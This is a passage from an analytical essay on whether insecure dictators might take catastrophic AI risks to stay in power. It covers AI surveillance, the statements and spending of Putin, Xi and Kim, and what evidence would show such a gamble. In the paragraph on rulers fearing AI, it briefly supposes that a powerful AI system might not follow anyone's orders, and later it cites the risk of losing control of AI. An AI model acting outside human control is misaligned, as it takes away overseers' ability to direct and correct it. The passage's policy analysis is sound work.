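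AI can also protect a ruler without a breakthrough. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, found that local unrest in China led officials to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could help to create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If surveillance raised the chance that the ruler in the last example would survive decline from 10% to 70%, the largest chance of catastrophe he would accept for a 10% chance of a breakthrough would fall from 90% to about 4%. AI could therefore remove his reason to gamble, though the surveillance could do terrible harm to his people.

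Finally, a ruler may be afraid of AI itself. Dictators often divide their armed forces among rival commanders so that no one can overthrow them. A very powerful AI system would concentrate power in whoever controlled it, possibly the chief engineer or the general guarding the data centre. The system might also not follow anyone's orders. China's government already worries about much smaller lapses, and since 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

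### What rulers have said and spent

Writers on AI races, including Emery-Xu and colleagues, often quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". In November 2025 he told a conference in Moscow that Russia must not depend on language models from abroad, and ordered officials to set up a national task force on AI. But if he has staked the country on anything, it is the war in Ukraine. Russia planned to spend about 13.5 trillion roubles on defence in 2025, roughly a third of the federal budget.

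Xi Jinping has called for China to become self-reliant in AI. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Companies and local governments spend much more. The technology company Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on computing and AI.

Xi has also urged caution. In April 2025 he told China's leaders that AI brought risks they had never faced before and had to remain safe, reliable and controllable. That July he asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. A ruler staking everything on a breakthrough would be unlikely to question such investment. In its account of Xi's talks with President Trump in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

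Xi's hold on power also makes a gamble for resurrection unlikely. Sudduth reports that military purges make a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely over the following three years. If Xi takes large risks with AI, he is more likely to do so because he feels secure than because he is desperate.

In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of North Korean attack drones that used AI, and said that unmanned weapons and AI should have the highest priority. This could be an example of an insecure ruler adopting military AI early, but his family has ruled for more than 75 years and he already has nuclear weapons to protect him. He may simply have noticed how useful drones were in Ukraine.

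All these statements are public, and rulers may talk about AI to attract investors, impress their neighbours or look modern. None of the statements shows a ruler accepting a bad bet for his country because he feared for himself.

### What would count as evidence of a gamble

Recklessness alone would not show that a leader was acting from fear of punishment, because secure leaders can also be reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It notes that the Trump administration already cites the danger of losing ground when it argues against regulation. Officials could reason this way without fearing prison or death.

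Timing would be more informative. If a ruler suddenly cancelled safety tests or moved money from the army to data centres just after a failed coup, when nothing had changed in other countries' AI, fear for his own position would be a plausible motive. Rivalry would be the simpler explanation if a foreign company had just announced a major advance.

Internal records could show what odds the ruler thought he faced. The most telling evidence would be a warning from his own scientists that the project would probably fail or cause great harm, followed by an order to go ahead. The evidence would be stronger if he or his advisers had also discussed what would happen to them if they accepted decline. Without such a warning, he might have believed that the project was good for the country.

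His responses to offers would also help separate his interests from his country's. A ruler who turned down a generous technology-sharing pact might just distrust the other side. If he accepted the same pact once it included a believable promise of safety for him and his family, he had probably refused it earlier because he feared for his own fate.

Researchers could also compare rulers whose countries are equally far behind in AI but who face different dangers after losing office. If rulers who could not leave office safely skipped tests or rushed AI into military use more often than secure rulers did, that would be better evidence than any single case. The comparison would have to account for how many chips and researchers each country had, because a ruler without them may want to gamble but be unable to.
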